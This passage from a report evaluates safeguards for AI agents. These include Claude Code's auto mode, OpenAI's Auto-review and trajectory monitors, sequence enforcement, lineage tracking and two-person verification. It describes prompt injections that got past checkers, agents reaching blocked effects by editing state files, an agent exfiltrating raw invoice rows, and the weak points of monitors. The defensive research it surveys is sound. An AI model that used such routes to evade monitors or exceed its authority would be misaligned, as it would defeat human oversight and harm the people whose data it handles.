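The zero is weak evidence of how well auto mode itself works, because Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted nearly all the attacks without a checker, leaving the classifier almost nothing to stop. The Codex results are better evidence of what a checker can add, since Auto-review cut successful attacks by about two thirds. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may already be out of date.

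Ten runs of one scenario also provide less evidence than ten different scenarios would. If no attack succeeds in 72 scenarios, a rough statistical bound on the success rate in similar scenarios is still about 4%. That bound does not cover an attacker who studies auto mode and designs a new kind of attack.

OpenAI's own tests are likewise mostly synthetic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of prompt injections that aimed to run hostile code or steal data. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the second figure fell to 90.2%, though they considered most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. For usability, they report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. They also say that users approve commands without fully understanding them, so Auto-review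 and the users may both have approved some requests by mistake.

### What the production sessions can support

None of these attack tests included human reviewers, so they can't show whether auto mode is safer than manual approval. Anthropic made that comparison using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to something like deleting rows from a production database. Harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

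This was not a randomised comparison, and the way Anthropic selected the sessions could account for some or all of the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be seriously harmful. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also look alarming, the share would be 2.4%. Converting a share of flagged sessions into a risk per session requires knowing how many sessions each mode had and how the flagging worked.

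Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and people who followed that advice would have done their most dangerous work under manual approval. Agents in auto mode would then have had fewer chances to do serious damage, such as deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode users could also have given their agents longer and more ambitious jobs, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

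Using a model to grade the sessions could also bias the result. The classifier typically errs by treating an action as having the user's consent when it doesn't. If the grading model tends to make the same mistake, it will record some of the harm the classifier missed as requested by the user, and the 2.4% will exclude those cases. Anthropic could answer most of these doubts by randomly assigning comparable sessions to each mode and having people who don't know the mode grade a sample. The present figures are some evidence that auto mode did not cause a surge of serious harm, but they are weak evidence that it more than halves such harm.

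### Independent tests and critics

Tests by outsiders have been less favourable, partly because they used harder cases. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the extent or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

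Ji and colleagues ran this test in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. They say their result does not contradict the 17%, since ordinary requests are rarely so ambiguous. But edits to project files are exempt by design, so a classifier that judged commands better would still not examine them.

A more recent paper, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a different weakness, which is that a command's text may not reveal what it does. The same "clean" command might delete temporary files in one project folder and source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. On 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, 62.7% still ended in harm with auto mode on, compared with 71.6% for an agent with no checker. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The runs without a checker took place outside Claude Code, so the classifier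 may not account for all of even these modest gaps.

In one of the hidden-harm tasks, the user asked the agent to run the project's database migration command, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the command was exactly what the user had requested. Wu and colleagues propose a checker called Caper, which first runs each command in a copy of the workspace, records what changes, and passes a short report to a language model. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the safe part of the migration.

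Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper reduced harm on the hidden-harm tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper blocked only 2.0% of matching tasks in which the same command was harmless. Caper's designers ran this test themselves. They used an agent and a classifier model from companies other than Anthropic, so the results bear more on auto mode's design than on the product Anthropic sells. Caper can't undo effects outside its copy, so a company would need a disposable duplicate of its database to test a deletion safely.

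Critics have concentrated on prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. On 27 August, Willison (2026) relayed a report by the security researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack that got Claude Code to run hostile code in auto mode. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop that code. Crosley explains in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's success rates of 60% to 80% come from sets of five runs, and that Rehberger does not offer them as a general rate. They are enough to show that an attacker could succeed despite the result of zero successes in 720 attempts.

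In both products, the checker may share the agent's blind spots, since auto mode usually has one Claude model judge another and Auto-review has one Codex agent judge another. Removing the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the checker but does not reduce this risk. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review does not protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

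### Where Anthropic still wants a person

Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The migration is such a change because it replaces a live database. The company could leave the 60 copy commands and 120 checksums to the classifier and write ask rules for the switch and the deletion, so the engineer decides on both.

Ask rules for shell commands match the beginning of a command, so a deletion that the agent words differently would not trigger the prompt. Anthropic suggests a hook, a small program that inspects the full text of each command, but this too could miss a deletion inside an existing script. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. Here, the company could withhold the agent's permission to delete tables until the engineer grants it, which would block the deletion however the agent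 phrased the command.

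## The case for checking the whole sequence

If the engineer grants delete permission before the test restore, the agent can still delete the old tables too early. Supporters of whole-sequence checks want software to track the agent's actions and check each new one against that history.

### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden outcome

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent obeys them by saving the invoices' raw rows, not just the totals, in a file called report.csv. Next, it requests permission to send the auditor this file. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may use the sending tool, and the file name looks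 ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to keep private.

This is a cumulative violation. Hossain and colleagues contrast it with a local violation, which is visible in the proposed action itself, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient. Highlighting the recipient on the approval prompt would help a reviewer catch a local violation but would not help with report.csv. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a shorter example, in which an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model whose steps looked acceptable but together breached its restrictions. The company then paused internal access to the model.

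Auto mode's classifier and Auto-review's reviewer also receive some of the agent's history, but each has to infer the state of the task from a long text every time it judges an action. Many supporters of whole-sequence checks would store that state separately, as a list of verified steps or a record of where each file came from.

### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI used a monitor that reads the trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who then inspects the record and can let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs.

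To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken unwanted actions. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions and that the ones they missed were all low in severity. It does not give the number of environments, a catch rate or a false alarm rate. The model may not have repeated its earlier actions, because its behaviour is partly random and OpenAI could not rebuild each environment perfectly. Because OpenAI chose environments with known failures, the replay provides little evidence about new kinds of failure.

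The severity judgements also need some care. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, and the damage was small only because the command timed out. OpenAI adds that it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt users less, which suggests that false alarms were frequent enough to be a nuisance.

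### An algorithm for enforcing an approved sequence

A monitor like OpenAI's has to infer what the user would object to. When a company has approved a sequence in advance, software can apply exact rules instead. American Express' *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes this design for jobs such as a money transfer, where the agent must first verify the customer's identity, validate the account and obtain approval. Zhang, Kweon and Han store the task as a graph in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). Each step is a node marked as to do, blocked, done or cancelled, and an arrow from one step to another means the second requires the first.

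An algorithm built from these elements would work as follows:

1. Match the proposed action to an approved step, and check that it names the right objects. If no step fits, allow the action only if it belongs to a class of harmless extras, such as reading the size of a table. Otherwise, escalate it to a person.
2. Look up the steps that must come first, and test whether each one is verified as complete. Check any limit on repeating the step.
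3. Allow the action if it passes. If a prerequisite is missing, hold the action and tell the agent which step to do. Escalate if the action breaks another limit or if the evidence about a prerequisite is unclear.
4. After the action runs, examine the result, and mark the step as complete only if the evidence supports it.
5. When the agent tries to finish, list every approved step that is still incomplete.

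The fourth instruction prevents the agent from certifying its own work. Zhang and colleagues mark a step as done only when the software holds a receipt showing that the step ran, not when the agent says it has finished. For the test restore, the receipt could be a comparison of row counts in the restored copy and the original. For step 4 of the migration, the software would need a receipt for each of the 60 tables.

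The algorithm handles the departures described earlier in different ways:

| What the agent tries | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| Follows 1-2-4-5-6-3-7 | Allows every step |
| Switches the service before comparing checksums | Holds the switch and names step 5 |
| Deletes archived invoices to free disk space | Finds no matching step and escalates |
| Copies the old tables again after the switch | Escalates, because the limit on repeats forbids it |
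| Names the new tables in the deletion command | Escalates, because the approved step names the old ones |
| Deletes the old tables before the test restore | Holds the deletion and names step 3 |
| Finishes without deleting the old tables | Lists step 7 as omitted |

In the early-deletion run, the agent would respond to the hold by running the test restore. The restore would fail, leaving step 3 incomplete and the deletion on hold. The old tables would remain, including the one the agent forgot to copy.

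The checker should accept any order that satisfies the migration's limits on order. Ten orders do, so a checker that requires the company's listed order, 1-2-3-4-5-6-7, rejects nine acceptable ones. The number of false alarms depends on how often agents choose those nine, but an agent has a good reason to start copying while a slow test restore runs. *PowerDAG* (2026), a system for analysing electricity grids, similarly lets two tool calls run in either order if neither depends on the other.

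### Writing the limits in temporal logic

Engineers can write such limits in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen before, after or always. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, use it to turn procedural manuals into rules that software can check, such as "no booking until the agent has checked the distance". The equivalent rule for the migration is that there must be no deletion until the restore is tested:

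¬delete(t) W restored(t)

The symbol ¬ means "not", t stands for a particular table, and W is the operator "weak until". The rule forbids deleting table t until a test restore of that table has succeeded. If no test succeeds, the deletion is forbidden for the whole run. Each table needs its own test, so a successful restore of the customer table doesn't allow the agent to delete the orders table. restored(t) must become true only when the restore succeeds. If it became true as soon as the agent issued the restore command, a failed test would allow the deletion.

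The limit on repeated copying needs a different rule, G(switch → G ¬copy), where G means "at every point from here on". Under this rule, the agent may never copy the old tables again once the service has switched. Both rules would permit a run in which the agent does nothing, so the company also needs F deleted, which means that the deletion must eventually happen. A checker cannot enforce this last rule by blocking bad actions, because blocking one action does not make the agent take another. MENTOR rejects the agent's request to finish while a duty is open, up to a preset limit on the number of calls.

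MENTOR also looks ahead by converting the rules into a game on a graph, in which the agent chooses an action and the environment determines the result. An action is unsafe if it breaks a rule now or makes a later breach unavoidable. Suppose the company permits only one backup, and the agent tries to delete it before the test restore. Deleting it breaks none of the rules above, so a checker that looked only at past steps would allow it. But the agent could then never test the restore, and so could never properly finish.

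### Conformance checking after the run

Companies were comparing records with approved procedures long before they used AI agents. Process mining uses software event logs to study business processes, and one part of it, conformance checking, compares a log with a model of the intended process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes three main methods. A rule-based check tests the log against each rule separately. Token replay runs the log through the model and marks where the model could not have taken the recorded step. An alignment finds the permitted run closest to the recorded one and lists the differences. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) calls alignments the state of the art.

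*Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) counts a run as conforming only if the log contains every required operation and no forbidden one. Conformance checking can therefore find omissions, as well as early deletions that did no harm, so the company can fix the problem before the next run.

These methods also produce a fitness score, which can mislead. A common formula for alignments counts the steps that the run added or left out, divides by the combined length of the recorded run and the shortest permitted run, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose the agent follows 1-2-4-5-6-7 and never tests the restore. It has left out one step, and the two lengths are six and seven, so the fitness is 1 − 1/13, or 92%. An agent that does everything except the final deletion also scores 92%. The first agent may have destroyed the only good copy of some data, while the second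 has left old tables on a disk. The company should read the list of differences and give the score little weight.

### Tracking where a file came from

Checking the order of actions would not reveal a problem in the invoice example, because the agent read the invoices, wrote a report and sent it to the auditor in the order the user had in mind. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a monitor that tracks lineage, meaning which earlier files and records went into each new one. A trusted recorder logs the actions the agent carries out, with their arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's own description of them.

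When the agent writes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L stands for the set of sources behind a file. Renaming report.csv or converting it to another format would not remove the raw rows from this set. The rule is deliberately broad, so the set can include a source that the agent opened but did not use. A legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw rows, and the auditor would receive nothing if the monitor blocked every file derived from them. The monitor must therefore check how the agent derived the file against the user's restriction.

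Before a consequential action, the monitor computes the combined effect and returns one of three verdicts. "Unknown" means that the recorded history is incomplete, "violation" means that the effect would break the user's policy, and "allowed" covers everything else. The separate "unknown" verdict prevents missing evidence from being treated as evidence of safety. In the tests, the software blocked violations and unknowns, although Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person with a note of what is missing. They also built an approval screen that shows human reviewers the same evidence.

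The first test of detection used 120 checkpoints where the next action would violate the policy. The monitor flagged 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of the 40 local violations and 69 of the 80 cumulative ones. At 120 harmless checkpoints, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

They then used the monitor to block actions in runs by two small language models, with attacks planted in the material the agents read:

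| | Monitor off | Monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, unsafe effects carried out | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
| Agent B, unsafe effects carried out | 58 of 120 (48.3%) | 7 of 120 (5.8%) |
| Agent A, harmless tasks completed | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
| Agent B, harmless tasks completed | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

With the links between files removed, the monitor caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations, and without any memory of earlier events it caught 16. When it ignored the user's policy and warned about sensitive actions in general, it caught 30, and its false alerts rose from five to 15. These results support checking the whole sequence, since the same software did far worse without a memory of earlier events.

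The test was still easy in some respects. The 120 violating checkpoints came from only 24 scenarios, with five variants of each, and no run went beyond 15 actions. Half of the checkpoints were violations, which would be a very high proportion in ordinary work. If one checkpoint in 100 were a violation, 10,000 checkpoints would produce about 89 correct alerts and 410 false ones at the measured rates, so fewer than one alert in five would be correct.

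The monitor also needs a nearly complete record. When Hossain and colleagues hid part of the record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations. The agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks because the software blocked unknown cases. A company whose agent works across several outside services, each with its own incomplete log, should expect results closer to these.

### What order enforcement has achieved

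Several groups have tested systems that enforce the order of an agent's actions as it works. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which lets developers write rules such as "authenticate the customer before reading an order". Agent-C checks each tool call before it runs and, if the call breaks a rule, has the model generate another. The table shows results for Agent-C and two other systems on simulated airline and retail customer service.

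| System | Agent and tasks | Measure | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | Runs that kept the rules | 70.0% | 100% |
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | Tasks completed within the rules | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| MENTOR (Anand and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 mini, airline | Tasks that succeeded in all five attempts | 34% | 61% |
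| MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, retail | Tasks that succeeded in all five attempts | 23% | 26% |
| Enforcement gate (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B, airline | Tasks that succeeded in one attempt | 39% | 54% |

The tests use different versions of the tasks and different measures of success, so the table can't rank the systems. Agent-C scores 100% because it is designed not to run calls that break the written rules, so its score is not evidence that the rules were right. The second row is more informative about the limits of enforcement, because the agent kept every rule and still failed more than half of the tasks.

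The result also depends on what the software does after it refuses an action. On retail tasks with a smaller model, Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge whether each action follows the policy. DynaGuard raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 38% to 77%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 26% to 10%. Agent-C raised completion to 53%. Anand and colleagues found that agents behind other checkers often kept repeating a blocked call, so when MENTOR blocks a call, it also names a useful next step. The extra checking takes time, and Agent-C's runs with the largest open model lasted 44% longer on average than unrestricted runs.

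Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an agent needs enforcement or only better information. They gave agents procurement projects in which a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and ordered others again. Qwen3-235B, working without extended reasoning, handled 38% of the projects without error when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, direct instructions at each turn to 84%, and enforcement to 98%. In one case the agent acknowledged that the checklist marked a step as done, then did the step again anyway.

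The 98% score is probably higher than a company should expect from an agent that plans its own work, because in these projects the user requested one step at a time. A simple program that attempted every request, with no understanding of the project, scored 99% behind the same gate, so the gate accounted for nearly all of the correct decisions. With extended reasoning, enforcement and direct instructions no longer differed significantly, so stronger agents may need the gate less often.

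Where a company attaches a rule also makes a large difference. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested agents that had to verify a bank customer's identity before changing any records. One design moved the agent through fixed phases, with verification before execution. It lowered task success for four of the five models, and the agent could bypass the check when the software misjudged which phase the agent was in. When the researchers attached the same requirement to the tools that change records, unauthorised changes fell to zero out of 467 and task success held up. For the migration, this suggests building the test for a successful restore into the deletion tool.

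### Matching raw commands to approved steps

All of these systems depend on recognising which step an action belongs to. This is easy when the agent has a tool named "delete old tables", and much harder when it has a general command line. The agent could write a script that copies, checks, switches and deletes, then run the script with one command. That single action would belong to all four steps, so the checker could not hold the deletion without holding the other three.

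Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured a simple form of the matching problem in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their software sorted tools into classes such as "destructive" or "financial" by looking for keywords in their names. It put 47 of 54 tools (87%) in exactly the right class. An early version treated the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it misread the names of tools for the messaging service Slack.

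*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) points out that process mining has a similar difficulty when a log records events in too much detail to reveal the activity behind them. Its solution is to have a language model label each event. That may work well, but it brings back the fallible judgement that exact rules were supposed to replace. The matcher that Zhang and colleagues used was right on at least 99.7% of turns in their procurement projects, where each request referred to a known step. On a different benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due, enforcing the matcher's decisions made a smaller model perform worse than it did with no help.

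A company can avoid much of this by giving the agent a separate tool for each consequential step and no other way to achieve the same effect. The agent could keep its command line for reading logs and testing queries, but only the deletion tool would have permission to delete tables. This takes some engineering work for each new kind of task, which is easier to justify for a monthly migration than for a job the company will do once.

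Even a perfect matcher needs a record of what has already happened. Kekatos and colleagues applied five rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action, to recorded agent runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the software flagged risky actions regardless of what had come before them. The results improved when the researchers used history that the recordings did contain. Flagging only bank transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account data cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, though detection of attacks also fell from 79% to 70%.

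### When the plan has to change

An agent sometimes has a good reason to leave the approved sequence. If the backup tool fails in the migration but the storage system can make a snapshot instead, a strict checker would never allow the deletion, because step 2 didn't happen. *SoK* (2026), a survey of reusable agent skills, describes this as trading flexibility for reliability, using the example of a coding agent that must write tests before it writes the program.

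Zhang and colleagues allow three changes to a plan during the run: canceling a step, replacing its prerequisites, or removing a single prerequisite. The company could use these to cancel the backup and make the deletion depend on a tested snapshot. The changes must come from the user's messages. If the agent could remove a prerequisite whenever a hold blocked it, the checker would enforce nothing. *SoK* adds that an attacker who can alter the rules, for instance through hidden instructions, defeats the whole mechanism. Someone with the authority to approve a deviation therefore has to be available, and supporters of second-person verification need to say who.

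Escalating every deviation would bring back many of the prompts that automated checking was meant to remove. The company can reduce the number of prompts by approving alternatives in advance, such as "a tested backup or a tested snapshot", and by letting the agent improvise within a step. If a copy command fails, the agent can try others without asking, as long as each one copies the named old tables to the named new ones.

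### Flawed plans and wrong contents

A checker enforces the plan it is given, even if the plan is bad. If the company forgets to require step 3 before step 7, the checker permits 15 orders instead of 10. In all five of the new orders, the agent deletes the old tables before it tests the restore. In one of them, 1-4-5-6-7-2-3, it deletes the tables before it makes the backup.

*Tether* (2026) offers a partial remedy. The engineer states a property that should always hold, such as "no deletion without a successful restore", and a language model tries to write a proof that the rules guarantee it for runs of any length. A separate program, Lean, checks the proof and rejects it if the language model has made a mistake. This can be useful because the property is a single statement, while the full set of rules in *Tether*'s experiments had 24 entries and many exceptions. But the engineer has to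 think of the property, and whoever forgot the limit when writing the plan may forget it again when stating the property.

Translating a manual into rules can introduce further mistakes. MENTOR has one language model write the rules and another invent example runs to test them. It then revises the rules until they are consistent with those runs. Anand and colleagues say that this consistency does not prove the rules capture every requirement. Compliance also dropped when they used weaker models for the translation. For a short plan such as the migration, the database engineer could reasonably check the rules herself.

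The agent can also follow a sound plan in the right order and still produce the wrong result. In the migration, steps 4 and 5 would pass any check that relied on the agent's incomplete list of tables. The checker has to take the list from the old database, and more generally needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proposes mainly checking the result. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same, and a verifier separate from the agent compares both with what the applications show afterwards. For the migration, the new database should contain every table and row from the old one, and the archived invoices should be untouched. In tests on 36 tasks, agents using this approach met such requirements more often than agents working from a list of steps, but used more computation. Because the verifier reads screens,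 it would miss a lost table that no screen displays.

Some errors in content don't show up in the structure of a run. Kekatos and colleagues applied their rules to 571 recorded cases. Many of the unsafe cases involved private information, false statements or bad advice. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe cases and 16.3% of the safe ones, which is hardly better than chance. An agent can take the right steps in the right order and still send the customer a false message, so a person or a program has to read the message too.

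## The case for verification by a second person

Approval prompts, automated checkers and sequence checks give little protection against a mistake by the person in charge. If the engineer in the migration wants to delete the old tables too early, she can approve the prompt herself. A clear message from her can lift many of auto mode's blocks, and a sequence checker will accept the new order of steps if she has the authority to change the plan. Supporters of second-person verification want someone who did not order, perform or first approve the deletion to confirm it.

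### Rules that stop one person acting alone

The best-known example is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. When the crew of a US Minuteman missile receives a launch order, both officers compare the order's code with a sealed copy kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. To launch, the officers must turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. The crew of another launch centre must also verify the order and turn its own keys.

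Requiring two officers to launch a nuclear weapon protects against an accidental launch and against an officer who wants to launch without orders. The US Air Force requires each of them to know the task and to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure by the other. But the crew checks only whether the order is genuine, and nobody has to confirm the president's decision to give it. Two engineers reviewing a database migration could leave a similar gap if both confirmed that the deletion request named real tables and neither checked whether the backup worked.

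Banks use a rule called maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, must authorise it before the bank sends it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and the checker may catch honest mistakes, such as an extra zero. Unlike the missile officers, the maker and the checker work one after the other, so the checker can examine the payment without the maker present.

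### Checking before, during and after the act

Nuclear plants also use second-person checks for routine work, such as opening a valve. In a peer check, a colleague confirms that the intended action is right before the operator performs it. In concurrent verification, the verifier also watches the operation. In independent verification, someone who did not watch examines the result afterwards.

The US Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) explains why the verifier should stay away while the operator works. If she watches the operator read the procedure, check the label and turn the valve, she will naturally assume that the valve is in the right position, even if the operator misread the label. If she arrives later and reads the procedure and the label herself, she will probably find the mistake. The Department therefore prefers to separate the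 operation and the check by time and distance.

For some operations, a later check would come too late. If a technician wrongly fits or removes a jumper (a temporary electrical connection), for example, critical equipment may shut down at once. For such work, the operator and the verifier should each identify the component independently and then agree on the action. The verifier should then watch the operator carry it out. The Department calls this "concurrent dual verification".

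| Form | When the second person checks | Possible use in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | At the moment of action, which needs both people | Two people must each release the deletion |
| Maker-checker | After one person has prepared the action and before it takes effect | One engineer writes the seven-step plan and another authorises it |
| Peer check | Just before the action | A colleague reads the table names in a copy command |
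| Concurrent verification | Just before and during the action | Two people separately identify the tables to delete, then agree |
| Independent verification | After the action, without having watched it | Someone inspects the restored backup |

An irreversible step such as the deletion needs a check before it happens, so concurrent verification is the plant method that fits best. Software can improve on this method, because a deletion command can wait while a second person examines the tables hours later, from another office and without talking to the first. The check is then as separate as an independent verification but still happens before the deletion.

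Independent verification suits the earlier steps because the company can still correct errors made in them. After the test restore, for example, a second engineer could compare the restored copy with the old database without reading the agent's report.

### When the agent asks to take a step early

A verifier in a nuclear plant doesn't correct the errors she finds. The Department of Energy defines verification as checking something against established criteria without ever changing the equipment. If a valve needs to move, the department says the supervisor should approve the change. The supervisor must make sure the change complies with any special controls, such as a lock that protects a maintenance crew. A verifier who moved the valve herself might not know about the crew.

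Industries that work from written procedures generally have similar rules for when a step must be skipped or taken early. The operator stops, leaves the equipment in a safe state and tells the supervisor. Someone with authority over the procedure approves a written change before work resumes. The record shows the original step, the change, the reason and who approved it.

By the same logic, two engineers who are there only to verify the migration have no authority to allow an early deletion. The deletion would change the plan, so the plan's owner has to authorise it. Suppose the agent has switched the service to the new tables and now asks to delete the old ones before the test restore, because the disk has no room for a restored copy. A suitable protocol would be:

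1. The software holds the deletion and limits the agent to reading data.
2. The agent submits a request that names the tables, the step it wants to postpone and its reason.
3. The software attaches the system's state from its own records, including the completed steps, the size and age of the backup, the tables in use and the free disk space.
4. The plan's owner reads the request and the state, then records a decision with reasons.
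5. The second person reads the same material without seeing the owner's decision. She writes down which tables would disappear and what the company could no longer recover, then allows or refuses the change.
6. The software shows each person the other's answer. If either refuses, the original order stands. They may discuss the request and change their minds, but their first answers stay in the record.
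7. If both agree, a separate program deletes the named tables once, within a few minutes, after testing that the state has not changed.
8. Someone who did not watch the deletion checks that the right tables are gone and the others are intact.

Hiding the owner's decision in step 5 follows from the Department of Energy's argument about watching. If the screen already shows the owner's approval, the second person is in much the same position as a verifier who has watched the operator tick off the item.

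Step 7 prevents the agent from using the approval for something else. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes a hypothetical employee who approves an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet that increases the quantity and changes the delivery address. Tsipursky argues that an approval should cover only the transaction on the screen, lapse if the transaction's terms change materially, and have an explicit time limit. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026) recommends that the agent only submit a proposal and that a process outside the agent carry it out after approval.

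The second person might ask why the test has to use the same disk. The company could borrow space on another server and restore the backup there, which would reveal the faulty backup while the old tables still existed.

The record should include the request, the state each person saw, their first and final answers, the times, and the command that ran. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* distinguishes documenting that oversight occurred from showing what it looked like at a particular decision.

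### Why one person should not be enough

The main argument for a second person is that one person's slip, haste or bad faith should not be enough to cause serious harm. For example, an engineer may misread a suffix and approve the deletion of the new tables instead of the old ones. The Department of Energy reasons that even a proficient operator can make a mistake, but that two are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. This reasoning is weaker if both people tend to miss the same errors.

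Haste affects judgement as well as attention. An engineer who has promised to finish tonight has a reason to hope the backup is sound. A colleague from another team has no such deadline, so she loses little by asking for a test restore.

Verification by a second person differs most from approval by the user when the user is acting in bad faith. An employee who wants to destroy evidence of fraud can tell an agent to delete the relevant tables and then approve the deletion herself, and an outsider who steals her password can do the same. If a second person had to approve, the employee would need an accomplice and the thief would need a second account. Agents add to the danger because someone who couldn't have written the deletion script can now ask for one in a sentence.

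Verification by a second person doesn't work if that person lacks the knowledge or the freedom to refuse. In March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft. Many authorities and airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, and under the European rule a cabin crew member came in when a pilot left. By 2017, German airlines had dropped the procedure. A cabin attendant might have opened the door for the captain, but probably couldn't have recognised a subtly wrong setting, so the rule gave less protection than the Air Force's requirement that both people understand the task. Similarly, a manager who can't read a database deletion command could sign off on it but would add little scrutiny.

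### Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act

European law requires verification by a second person in one narrow area, remote biometric identification. Systems for this purpose identify people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing a face from a security camera with a database of pictures from the internet. Under the text the European Commission publishes, an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

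The Act's *Recital 73*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, justifies the rule on the grounds that a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. The two people may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic logs of the separate verifications could be enough.

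The requirement to verify "separately" seems to rule out a second person who merely countersigns. But unlike the migration protocol, the article does not require the deployer to hide the first person's answer from the second. If the second person sees "match confirmed" before looking at the two faces, the log may show two verifications even though the first influenced the second.

The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a claimed identity, such as a face scan that unlocks an account. The European Commission gives another example of a system outside the rule, a camera at a stadium entrance that checks visitors against a list of banned people. Visitors have to step in front of the camera, so the identification isn't remote.

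The two-person requirement also has a large exception: it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A member state's law could therefore let one police officer act on a match, although a wrong match could lead to an arrest. Where no such law exists, police remain bound by the requirement.

The AI Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14, based on the amendments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The two-person rule will take effect with the other postponed duties in December 2027. Even then, it will not require a second person for an agent that deletes a database or sends a payment.

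### Two approvers for agents

Software teams require second approvals for changes to code, often through a protected branch. This is a shared version of the code that nobody can change until a set number of reviewers approve. Payment systems can require two authorised users for a wire transfer. Amazon Web Services offers multi-party approval for some sensitive operations, including access to backup vaults. A company names a team of approvers and sets how many must agree. Each approver reviews the request independently within a time limit. These controls can apply to an agent's actions as well as a person's.

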